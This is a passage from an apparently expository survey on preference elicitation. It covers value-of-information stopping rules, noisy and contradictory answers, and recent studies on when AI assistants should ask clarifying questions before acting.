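The same error occurs on a small scale with A, B and C. At a cost of 0.01 per question, the myopic rule first compares A with C, the most valuable single comparison. It then stops because only 0.0072 remains to be gained, which leaves a net gain of 0.1033. A better plan starts by comparing A with B, even though that looks like the worst first question. If the user prefers A, then A is their best option. If not, comparing B with C settles the choice. This plan gains 0.1048 after costs.

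Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole interview as one decision problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a standard model for choosing a series of actions when the true state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The possible actions are asking a question and choosing an option, and choosing ends the process. If *P* is the analyst's current probability distribution over utility functions, the value of being in that position is the larger of

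- the expected utility of the best option under *P*, and
- the largest value, over all questions *q*, of −*c*(*q*) + γ Σᵣ P(*r*) V\*(*P*ᵣ).

In the second line, *c*(*q*) is the cost of the question, *P*ᵣ is the distribution after answer *r*, V\* is the value of that new position, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for slightly less. The analyst should stop when the first number is at least as large as the second. Because V\* includes the value of every later question, a question can be useful for what it makes possible. The probabilities of each *r* can also account for wrong answers.

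V\* is hard to compute because it needs a value for every distribution the analyst could reach. Boutilier approximated it with a simple function that his program adjusted through trial calculations. For a problem with four outcomes and six options, these calculations took more than three hours on a computer of the time, but choosing each question afterwards took only hundredths of a second. The approximation was rough, and the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. In some runs of the seven-outcome problem, it kept asking about one outcome when it already had enough information to choose. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes the sequential approach as the right way to balance burden and benefit, but uses the myopic value instead because the sequential one is too hard to compute.

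Some methods look further ahead with less computation. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) deals with expert systems for diagnosis, which face the same problem when deciding whether to order another test. If no single test is worth its cost, the method ranks the tests by net value and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth more than it costs, the system carries out the top-ranked test. In Boutilier's example, asking about two neighbouring outcomes is worth 0.1 and costs 0.04, so evaluating such a pair would be enough to start the interview.

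Tolpin (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, studied how to choose one item from a set after taking measurements that are costly and may be inaccurate. He found that myopic estimates, which consider only a single measurement, often put the value of measuring far too low. His alternative considers more than a single measurement but not every possible sequence, and it did much better in tests.

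How much harm the myopic rule does depends on the problem. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) cites a proof that looking one step ahead can be arbitrarily worse than looking two or more steps ahead. But *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reports that looking only one step ahead does little harm when software is getting to know a new user. It attributes this to correlations between people's preferences on different matters, which let each answer also help predict the answers to unasked questions. This explanation implies that the harm should grow when the software can ask only a few questions or has a poor model of those correlations.

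A value of zero is therefore hard to interpret. *HB-PVI* (2026) applied a one-step rule to software that recognises people's activities and can pay for labelled examples from a new person. The rule stopped in 99.6% of 10,152 decisions under different costs because the next purchase was not worth its price. Only 72 decisions had a positive one-step value, all for the same participant. The labels may have been useless for everyone else, but Boutilier's example would produce the same zeros. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by checking the expected loss. If it is also close to zero, little is left to gain. The analyst can evaluate questions in groups if the loss is large.

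### Paying for precision

Salo and Hämäläinen model the cost differently. Their analyst decides in advance how precisely to measure a preference, and the cost rises with precision.

The model has two attributes, and the user has said that the first matters at least as much as the second. The unknown quantity is the ratio *r* = *w*₁/*w*₂. There is an option for every pair of non-negative scores with *v*₁² + *v*₂² = 1, so for any ratio some option is exactly right. The user gives an upper limit on the ratio, which is *r* multiplied by an error factor ε of at least 1. The analyst then picks the option with the highest value under any remaining weights, which is the one that would be ideal if the ratio were equal to the limit. The resulting loss is

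(1 / (1 + *r*)) × [√(1 + *r*²) − (1 + *r*²ε) / √(1 + *r*²ε²)].

Suppose the true ratio is 2. With no upper limit, the analyst chooses the option that scores 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second, and the loss is 0.079. An upper limit of 4 reduces the loss to 0.018, a limit of 3 to 0.0075, and a limit of 2.2 to 0.0005. Lowering the limit from 3 to 2.2 is worthwhile only if the burden on the user is less than 0.007 in the same units.

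The analyst does not know *r* or ε in advance, so Salo and Hämäläinen average the loss over both. If σ measures how loose the user's limits tend to be and C(σ) is the cost of achieving that precision, the analyst should choose σ to minimise

expected loss(σ) + C(σ).

If high precision takes enough effort, the best σ is above zero, and an incomplete description of the user's preferences is better than a complete one. This is likely because the loss is almost flat close to ε = 1, so the last improvements in precision barely reduce it.

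Salo and Hämäläinen offer this as a conceptual framework and doubt that anyone would use it directly. Specifying the probability distributions would take far too many questions. The model also assumes that the user cares only about the average loss, not the risk of a large one. In practice, they advise continuing at any stage only if the expected loss will fall by at least as much as the extra questions cost.

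### Putting time and utility on one scale

All these rules subtract the time and effort a question takes from the gain in utility, so both must be in the same units. The conversion is easiest when the options have a monetary value. Suppose a question takes two minutes of someone's time, worth $60 an hour, so it costs $2. If one unit on the scale used to value A, B and C is worth $200, the question costs 0.01, as in the example. If one unit is worth $1,000, the cost is 0.002, and a second question is worthwhile whichever way the user answers the first. If one unit is worth $100, the cost is 0.02, and the analyst should stop after one question.

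For some decisions, the cost of asking more questions hardly matters. Salo and Hämäläinen mention the siting of large facilities, where a few more hours of interviews cost almost nothing compared with the options. In such cases, the reasons to stop are fatigue and unreliable answers.

Medical decisions have no natural price, but the standard gamble gives the scale a meaning. In the prenatal study, a loss of 0.02 is as bad as a 2% chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. Many women would probably answer several more questions if doing so could avoid that loss. The researchers set the threshold by judging when a recommendation is good enough, without deriving it from the value of a woman's time.

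Averaging over different people raises another problem, because a utility function has no natural unit. Doubling all of one person's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged, including their preferences among gambles, but it can change which option has the highest average. Suppose two types of user are equally likely. The first values option P at 1 and option Q at 0.6, and the second values P at 0 and Q at 0.5. Q has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.5. If the analyst doubles the first type's utilities, P has the higher average, 1 against 0.85. Expected losses and the values of questions are also averages over these utilities, so they change too.

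Boutilier examined this problem in later work on what he called "expected expected utility" and showed that decisions can depend on how the analyst represents each possible utility function. Setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 gives a definite answer, but it assumes that the gap between the two matters equally to everyone. In his paper on the sequential approach, he suggests that readers concerned about this think of utility as an amount of money, which works better for products and suppliers than for prenatal tests.

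Comparing the burden of two kinds of question is easier than weighing either against the user's utility. *QUIVER* (2026) describes a program that can ask for a pairwise comparison or ask the user to adjust one objective of an outcome. Based on earlier research, it treats the adjustment as 1.15 times as burdensome, so it asks for one only when it expects at least 15% more information than from a comparison. Such a ratio is enough for choosing the next question but not for deciding when to stop.

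The cost also varies between people, and asking about it takes time. Boutilier assumes a constant cost per question for simplicity, but notes that it could reasonably depend on the user. The analyst needs only a rough figure, however. After the user has said that *w* is below 0.5, another question is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.0125, which is $2.50 on the scale where 1 is worth $200. The analyst therefore only needs to know whether the user would spend two more minutes for an expected gain of $2.50.

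## Allowing for wrong and inconsistent answers

The values calculated for the questions about A, B and C assume that the user never makes a mistake. But users misread questions, hesitate between close options and answer differently on another day. If the errors are random, an analyst can allow for them by adding an error rate to the response model. Errors that all push in the same direction are a separate problem, because more questions do not average them out.

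### What an unreliable answer is worth

Suppose the user answers "is *w* at least 0.5?" correctly 80% of the time, whatever *w* is. A "yes" raises the probability that *w* is at least 0.5 from 50% to 80%. The average weight becomes 0.65, which makes A worth 0.655. After a "no", the average is 0.35 and C is worth 0.62. The expected value after asking is 0.6375, so the question is worth 0.0375, a third of the 0.1125 it would be worth if the user were always right.

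If the user is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing. A "yes" makes A worth 0.585 and a "no" makes C worth 0.54, so the analyst chooses B, worth 0.6, in either case.

The answers still contain information. If the analyst asks twice and the errors are independent, the user says "yes" both times in 26% of interviews. After two "yes" answers, the probability that *w* is at least 0.5 is 69%, A is worth 0.617, and switching to it gains 0.017. The two answers together are therefore worth about 0.0045.

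| Independent answers to the question | Value if each is right 80% of the time | Value if each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0615 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 0.0735 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0850 | 0.0122 |
| 8 | 0.1034 | 0.0259 |

With 80% accuracy, the first answer is the most valuable. With 60% accuracy, the first answer adds nothing, the second adds 0.0045, the third 0.0030 and the fourth 0.0047. An analyst using a myopic rule would therefore stop before asking anything, however little the questions cost.

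Assuming that answers to a repeated question are independent is optimistic, because people remember what they said and tend to repeat it. In practice, the analyst would ask different questions that bear on the same weight.

### Increasing returns to information

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied the general problem of choosing the best of several alternatives after noisy measurements. They showed that an extra measurement can be worth more than the one before it, and that returns diminish only once each alternative has had enough measurements. So when many alternatives look the same at the start, it is often better to ignore some completely, because a small number of measurements spread over all of them may leave too little evidence about any one to change the choice.

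Economists have known of this effect since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which information has increasing returns over some range, as *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* explains. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that this depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that returns always diminish under another natural measure. This doesn't help an interviewer much, because the user's burden depends on the number of questions, and the returns to each additional question can still increase.

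Increasing returns also remove a guarantee that would otherwise justify the myopic rule. If each observation added less than the one before, choosing observations one at a time would achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that returns from information don't always diminish this way, even in simple models, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. Tolpin adds that returns can rise and fall several times before they finally diminish, as they do in the 60% column.

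A simple remedy is to value questions in batches. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends finding the number of repetitions that gives each possible experiment its highest average value per repetition, then running the experiment with the highest average. For the user who is right 60% of the time, the best batch is eight answers, worth 0.0032 each. If a question costs 0.002, the batch costs 0.016 and gains 0.026, so the interview is worth starting. If a question costs 0.01, no batch gains more than it costs, so the myopic rule is right to stop, even though it considers only the value of the next answer.

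For long series, listing every pattern of answers is impractical. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* avoids this by using the fact that the combined evidence from many tests roughly follows a normal distribution, which is easy to calculate with.

### Stopping when a large loss is unlikely

If any answer could be wrong, the analyst can never rule out a weight. The maximum regret of B stays at 0.3 however many questions the user answers, so a rule that requires proof never ends the interview. The usual replacement is to stop once the probability that the loss exceeds a set tolerance is no higher than a chosen risk level.

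Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the risk level is 10% and the user answers correctly 80% of the time. After one "yes", the analyst would choose A, which loses more than 0.05 whenever *w* is below 0.5. The probability that *w* is below 0.5 is still 20%, so the interview continues. A second "yes" lowers that probability to 6%, so the analyst stops.

"No" answers are harder to handle. After a series of them, the analyst would choose C, which loses more than 0.05 for any user with *w* above 0.4375. Repeating the same question can never bring the probability of such a loss below 12.5%, because the question does not separate weights just below 0.5 from lower ones. The analyst has to ask a different question, such as whether the user prefers B to C.

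This rule also works better for the earlier user with *w* = 0.3, whose undetected mistake made B look certain to be best. After the same two answers (at least 0.5, then below 4/7), an analyst who assumes answers are 80% accurate still leans towards B, but gives it only a 34% chance of being best and a 55% chance of losing more than 0.05. The interview therefore continues, and later answers can correct the mistake.

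### A tolerance rule for ratio judgements

In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek work out such a rule for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method in which the user says how many times better one option is than another. Each option has a true priority, and *u* is its logarithm. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the ratio the user gives for options *i* and *j*, the error model is

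log *a*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ + error,

where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.3, about two thirds of the answers are within a factor of 1.35 of the truth, so a true ratio of 3 usually comes out between 2.2 and 4.1.

The program estimates every *u* by least squares. The variance of the estimated difference between two options depends on the comparisons that connect them, in the same way that the electrical resistance between two points depends on the wires that connect them. If a chain of three comparisons is the only link between two options, the variance of their estimated difference is 3σ². Comparing the two directly once reduces it to 0.75σ². A direct comparison is always the single question that most reduces the variance of a particular difference.

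After each answer, the program takes the option with the highest estimate as the leader and calculates

β = Σⱼ F(−(*g*ⱼ + 0.051) / (*s*√*R*ⱼ)).

The sum covers every rival *j*. Here *g*ⱼ is the leader's estimated lead over that rival, in logarithms, *R*ⱼ is the resistance between the two, *s* is the current estimate of the noise, and F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's *t* distribution. The 0.051 is −log(0.95), which corresponds to a tolerance of 5%. Each term is the probability that choosing the leader instead of that rival would lose more than 5% of the rival's priority. Adding the terms counts some cases twice, so β is an upper limit on the probability of a loss above 5%. The interview ends when β is at most 10%.

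A published set of judgements about how much people consume of seven drinks shows the calculation, here with no tolerance and an initial noise estimate of 0.3. Six comparisons are enough to link all the drinks, and they put water first. A direct comparison puts coffee at half of water's level, which leaves a 7.4% chance that coffee is really ahead. Milk is at only a quarter of water's level, but its chance is also 7.4% because four uncertain comparisons separate it from water. The chances for the six other drinks add up to 35%. Comparing water directly with tea and with beer lowers the total to 4.9%, so the rule stops after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons. The full set of 21 also puts water first.

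Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the rule with 1,000 simulated users in each of six settings. With *n* options, an interview began with *n* comparisons and could include up to 2*n* more.

| Options | Noise (σ) | Average extra comparisons | Limit | Interviews ended by the bound | Of those, loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 | 22 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 | 22 | 51% | 1.8% |
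| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 | 22 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 | 30 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 | 30 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 | 30 | 28% | 9.5% |

The rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra comparisons. When the bound ended the interview, losses exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of cases, against the nominal 10%, although the confidence interval for the 9.5% figure runs from 6.6% to 13.5%. The bound is usually cautious, but it covers only the interviews it ended. In the noisiest setting, 72% of interviews reached the limit without meeting the standard.

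The rule did not find the best option much more often than asking a fixed number of questions did. In six comparisons with fixed-length interviews that were on average at least as long, the rule with the recommended settings did significantly better in one and never significantly worse. Its main advantage is therefore that the user can see whether a particular recommendation has met the standard.

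The results depend on the analyst's initial estimate of the noise. The table uses a cautious estimate of 0.6, which is higher than the true noise in any simulation. With an initial estimate of 0.3 and true noise of 0.5, interviews ended sooner, but 17.1% to 17.7% of the interviews stopped by the bound had losses above 5%. The simulated users also never got tired, and their errors did not depend on the order of the questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say that the main next step is to test the method on people.

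### Checking the results after every answer

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the analyst decides in advance how many answers to collect. If the analyst instead recalculates the interval after every answer and stops as soon as it excludes zero, the error rate rises above 5%, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference.

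Suppose two options are equally good, and each answer is a rating of the difference between them with normally distributed error. An analyst who checks for a difference after each of 10 answers will wrongly find one 19% of the time. With 100 checks, this rises to 37%, and an analyst who keeps collecting answers and checking indefinitely is certain to find one eventually.

Checking whether to stop does not distort a correct posterior, which is the analyst's probability distribution over the user's possible preferences after updating on the answers. The analyst updates using the probability of the user's answers under each possible set of preferences. The decision to stop and the choice of each question depend only on answers already counted, so they provide no further evidence about the user.

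The user who is right 60% of the time provides a check on this argument. The analyst keeps asking "is *w* at least 0.5?", updates the odds after every reply, and stops once either answer has at least a 90% probability of being true. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each "no" divides them by 1.5, so the analyst stops when one answer leads by six. The odds are then 11.4 to 1, which means an 8.1% chance of being wrong. Interviews take 25 replies on average, and the analyst is wrong in exactly 8.1% of them.

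The posterior is correct only if the response model and the initial probabilities are. If the analyst assumes 80% accuracy when it is actually 60%, a lead of two is enough to stop. The analyst then reports a 6% chance of error, but the true chance is 31%.

The calculated probabilities also depend on the prior. Analysts often use a flat prior, which treats every size of difference as equally likely. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of normally distributed measurements, the posterior probability that a value is positive is then one minus the one-sided *p*-value. So, as *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) points out, stopping when this probability first exceeds 95% is the same procedure as repeatedly checking a significance test. A flat prior also implies that near-ties are very rare, so the probabilities will be too extreme if many users are nearly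 indifferent. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use a flat prior for the priorities, so the evidence that their 10% is realistic comes from the simulations, not from the argument about stopping.

Mistakes about near-ties do little harm, which is a reason to base stopping on expected loss instead of the probability of error. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* notes that stopping on expected loss gives no guaranteed error rate but is optimal for the losses it targets if the analyst has specified the costs correctly. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) gives an example in which stopping on cost took 119 samples on average, while the best fixed plan took 207 and had more than twice the total cost. The chance of a wrong choice was lower when sampling ended early, because a mistake could then be more expensive and the rule required stronger evidence. A fixed 10% risk level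 is easier to explain to a user, but it doesn't account for this difference.

### Guarantees that hold for every user

Some analysts want an error rate that holds whatever the user's preferences are, without relying on initial probabilities. Stopping rules that achieve this use a boundary that is valid at all times simultaneously, so the analyst can check as often as they like.

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Precision-Guaranteed Stopping Rules for Contextual Learning*, derive such a boundary for choosing the best action for each type of case, such as the best treatment for each type of patient. For two actions and one type of patient, let *D* be the observed lead of the better action, δ the smallest difference that matters, SE the standard error of *D*, and α the acceptable chance of error. With *n* measurements of each action, the rule is approximately to stop when

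(*D* + δ) / SE > √(2 log(1/α) + 2 log(*n* + 1)).

With α = 5%, the left-hand side must reach about 4 after 100 measurements of each action and about 4.5 after 1,000. A one-sided test at a time fixed in advance requires only 1.64. Raising the threshold from 1.64 to 4 to allow stopping at any time means collecting roughly six times as much data for the same difference.

On three test problems, Ding and colleagues' stopping rule needed between 1,020 and 16,722 measurements on average to reach 95% precision. That was 7% to 33% fewer than an established sequential procedure needed and about a tenth of what an earlier stopping boundary required. All the methods met the precision target. The guarantee assumes independent measurements with normally distributed errors, and one person could not answer nearly that many questions, so the rule is better suited to computer simulations or data from many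 people.

Posterior probabilities can support similar guarantees if the analyst sets a higher threshold for stopping. *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification* (2019) proposes stopping when the posterior probability that the recommended option is best passes a threshold close to 1.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply the idea to the comparisons used to train reward models. Their program must work out which response people prefer in each of a list of pairs. It calculates a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the responses in each pair, and keeps asking until every interval lies entirely above or below zero. It then gets every pair right with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of error.

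The position of an interval therefore matters as well as its width. A narrow interval that includes zero calls for more questions, even when a wider one far from zero needs none. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with *d* unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A method that always reduces the greatest uncertainty needs about *d*/ε² comparisons, while one that concentrates on unresolved pairs needs about *d* + 1/ε². For 50 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 5,000 comparisons against 150, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

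Their guarantee requires extra answers, because the confidence interval is valid only if the choice of questions does not depend on earlier answers, and their program chooses questions adaptively. Once the program has settled every pair, it must collect a fresh set of answers to the questions from its main phase and fit the final reward model to those. An analyst using a posterior could keep the original answers. The method also has no error tolerance, so it can use most of its questions on pairs where the two responses are almost equally good and a mistake would hardly matter.

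### Answers that contradict each other

Random errors sometimes produce answers that no set of weights can satisfy. Suppose the user says they prefer A to B, which requires *w* to be at least 4/7 (about 0.571), and then says they prefer C to A, which requires *w* to be at most 7/15 (about 0.467). If the analyst treats both answers as strict constraints, no value of *w* remains possible.

Salo and Hämäläinen describe two ways of dealing with inconsistent answers. One is to restore consistency afterwards by asking the user to change or withdraw earlier answers. Users may be unwilling, and withdrawing one answer casts doubt on the others. Software can find the smallest set of answers to remove, but it may discard those the user is surest of. In the example, removing either answer restores consistency, so the software has no basis for choosing between them. Keeping the first answer leads to A,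 and keeping the second leaves B and C.

The other way is to prevent contradictions. Before each question, the software shows the user what their earlier answers imply, for instance that someone who prefers A to B must also prefer A to C. If the user disagrees with an implication, it can be hard to tell which earlier answer to change. Asking for broad statements instead of precise ones reduces contradictions but makes the answers less decisive.

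Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, instead give each answer a margin of error. They developed the method for high-stakes choices such as how to allocate scarce housing to homeless people. If a user says they prefer *x* to *y*, the analyst assumes only that

V(*x*) − V(*y*) ≥ −ε,

where ε is zero or more and can differ between answers. The margins for all the answers may add up to at most a budget Γ. The analyst then minimises the maximum regret over all the weights that remain.

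Reconciling the two contradictory answers takes a budget Γ of at least 0.073. With Γ = 0.1, the possible weights run from 0.429 to 0.5, and B is best throughout that range. This is surprising, because the user ranked C above A and A above B. It follows from the assumption that people give wrong answers only when two options are close, which places this user near the points where A ties with B and with C. Doubling the budget to 0.2 widens the range to 0.286 to 0.6. B is still the recommendation, with a maximum regret of 0.071.

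To choose the budget, Vayanos and colleagues suggest assuming that a random shock with standard deviation σ affects the value of each option. For *K* questions and a probability *p* that the budget is large enough, they set

Γ = 2σ√*K* × erf⁻¹(2*p* − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. With σ = 0.02, ten questions and *p* = 95%, Γ is about 0.15. Forty questions would double it.

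An alternative is to limit the number of wrong answers, whatever their size. If one of the two answers may be wrong, *w* can be anything up to 0.467 or anything from 0.571, and all three options are still possible. Vayanos and colleagues consider their own model more realistic and less cautious. Their model is reasonable when users hesitate between close options, but it fails when they press the wrong button. Suppose a user with *w* = 0.9 correctly prefers A to B and then chooses C over A by accident. Allowing for that error would require a margin of 0.65. With Γ = 0.1, the analyst would recommend B and report a regret of zero, although A is better for this user by 0.23.

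When the response model allows for errors, the analyst doesn't need to remove contradictions. If a "yes" and a "no" to the same question are equally reliable, they cancel out and the probabilities return to their initial values. Contradictions can also show how noisy the user's answers are. In the drinks example, the first six judgements implied that people consume four times as much water as tea, but the direct comparison gave a ratio of three. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's method uses such disagreements to estimate the noise, *s*. Larger disagreements raise β, so a less consistent user has to answer more questions. An analyst who removed contradictions before calculating the bound would lose this information about noise and stop too early.

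## When an AI assistant should ask before acting

Someone who tells an AI assistant to book a flight to London usually hasn't said how much they want to pay or whether they would accept a stopover. The assistant, a language model that can act through software, can book the flight it thinks they would prefer or ask. This is close to the original interview problem, with one user, one task and often only a few possible actions. The main difference is that the probabilities come from a language model, whereas Chajewska and colleagues had to estimate them from earlier patients.

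### Asking only when the answer is worth the trouble

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the myopic rule to this choice. Their assistant works through four steps at each turn:

1. The language model gives a probability to each thing the user might want or need, such as each of 15 possible diagnoses.
2. For several candidate questions, the model predicts what the user would answer in each case. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so there are only a few answers to consider.
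3. The assistant adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again.
4. The assistant uses these probabilities to calculate each question's value and subtracts its cost. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

Asking the model for new probabilities is simpler than calculating them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, but the new probabilities may be inconsistent with the old ones. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely and a correct choice is worth 1. If the model would assign 70% probability to the same possibility whether the user said yes or no, the calculation would give the question a value of 0.2 (0.7 − 0.5), even though the answer makes no difference.

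The researchers chose a penalty of between 0.01 and 0.20 per question and did not measure anyone's time or effort. A correct diagnosis is worth 10, and a correct guess among 100 animals in a parallel game is worth 1. With a penalty of 0.05, a question must raise the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points to be worthwhile in the animal game, but by only 0.5 percentage points in the medical task.

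A rule based on confidence alone doesn't account for this difference. In one animal game, the assistant stopped after eight questions because the value of another question had fallen to 0.05. It was only 55% sure of its guess, but the guess was correct. Under a rule requiring 90% confidence, it would have asked 17 questions and made the same guess. In one diagnosis, the assistant was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but it was wrong. Another question was still worth 0.70, so it continued through question 13 and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

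Dong and colleagues also tested flight recommendations and online shopping. For flights, the assistant saw a user's five earlier choices and had to pick one of three new flights. For shopping, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the request. The table shows the scores after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. Scores in the first two rows are totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so their maximum is 20.

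| Task and model | Rule, cost 0.01 | Best alternative, cost 0.01 | Rule, cost 0.05 | Best alternative, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis, GPT-4.1 | 14.14 | 14.40 (fixed number of questions) | 9.07 | 8.30 (fixed number) |
| Animals and diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.38 | 5.96 (model decides when to ask) | 4.05 | 3.79 (model decides) |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 (fixed number) | 0.25 | 0.22 (fixed number) |
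| Flights, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.24 (90% confidence) | 0.23 | 0.21 (model decides) |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% confidence) | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |
| Shopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.57 (fixed number) | 0.50 | 0.51 (70% confidence) |

The best alternative changes from row to row, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error. The value-of-information rule did about as well or better without this tuning, which is its main practical advantage.

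The largest lead, 1.36 points, comes from a separate comparison over five costs with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animals and diagnosis. At a cost of 0.05, the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65, although the table shows a lead of only 0.26 for the same model, task and cost. The rule lost at higher costs, scoring 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10, and −0.96 at 0.20, where asking nothing scored 0.

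That last result shouldn't happen if the probabilities are right, because an assistant that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. The same problem appears in the animal games behind the table. At a cost of 0.05 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 4.2 questions per game, for a total cost of 0.21, and guessed correctly 15% of the time, which was worth 0.15. It evidently overestimated how informative the answers would be.

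### When the user can correct the result

In those tests the exchange ends when the assistant acts, but a user who gets the wrong answer can often say so. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such corrections. In its program, REVOIR, a language model proposes five interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program converts the scores to probabilities, drafts an answer and up to five questions, and simulates the user's reply under each interpretation. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now, counting what a correction would add.

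Suppose one interpretation has a 60% probability and another 40%, the right answer is worth 1, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.05 from that value. If the assistant's answer is final, answering now is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 0.95. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, because the user has to correct the answer only 40% of the time. Asking first is then better only if a correction subtracts more than 0.125, as it might if the assistant has already bought a ticket.

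Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant:

| Method | Questions, assistant ends | Score | Questions, user ends | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, low word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
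| REVOIR, high word limits | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, high word limits | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Model reasons, then decides | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| No questions or corrections | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

With high word limits, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions when the user could end the exchange, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. With low limits, it asked half as many questions, but corrections raised the total slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. For the other methods in the table, the total was higher when corrections were possible.

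REVOIR mostly saves the user effort. A model that simply reasoned about what to do scored just as well when users could correct it, but it needed about five questions and corrections instead of two. The differences in quality are small partly because the range of scores is narrow in practice. Even a model that had seen the right answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.619.

REVOIR did better on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it would satisfy another 0.05% of the preferences. REVOIR stopped because it estimated that further questions would reveal almost nothing, even though over 40% of the preferences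 were still unsatisfied. Either its beliefs left out some preferences or its plans failed to follow them.

Instead of asking or guessing, an assistant can also cover several interpretations at once. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. With some reasoning effort, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, although the scoring did not penalise length. This works for requests for information, but not for actions such as buying a ticket, where an assistant can't sensibly act on every interpretation.

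### Do assistants ask about the right things?

An assistant can reach a good final result even if some of its questions weren't worth asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether each question was worth asking, using Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or nurses. The assistant gets a request and incomplete records. An operator, either a person or a simulation, knows the missing facts but answers only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

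Optimisation software calculates how much each missing fact matters. It gives every plan a loss from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. For a fact *h*, it then calculates

regret of not knowing *h* = minₓ max(loss of plan *x* without *h*, loss of plan *x* with *h*).

This is minimax regret with just two possible situations, so if it is zero, learning the fact cannot improve the decision.

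A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about, if it doesn't change the best action. In a candy-blending task, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so not knowing the price leads to zero regret. The current price of maltose does change the best recipe, and not knowing it leads to a regret of 0.093.

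The regret from not knowing a fact also depends on what else the assistant knows. In a task with two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on rides has no effect on its own, but not knowing it causes a regret of 0.141 once the assistant knows the other facts. Boutilier's example presents the same difficulty, since no single question has any value but two together do.

As a control, Tang and colleagues pair important facts with similar ones that leave the best plan unchanged. For example, the best routes change if one vehicle must return by 10:00, but not if the other must return by 10:40. The next table shows the average loss of each assistant's first plan and how often the assistant asked about each kind of fact.

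| Assistant | Loss when told every fact | Loss when it must ask | Asked about important facts | Asked about control facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 36% | 29% |
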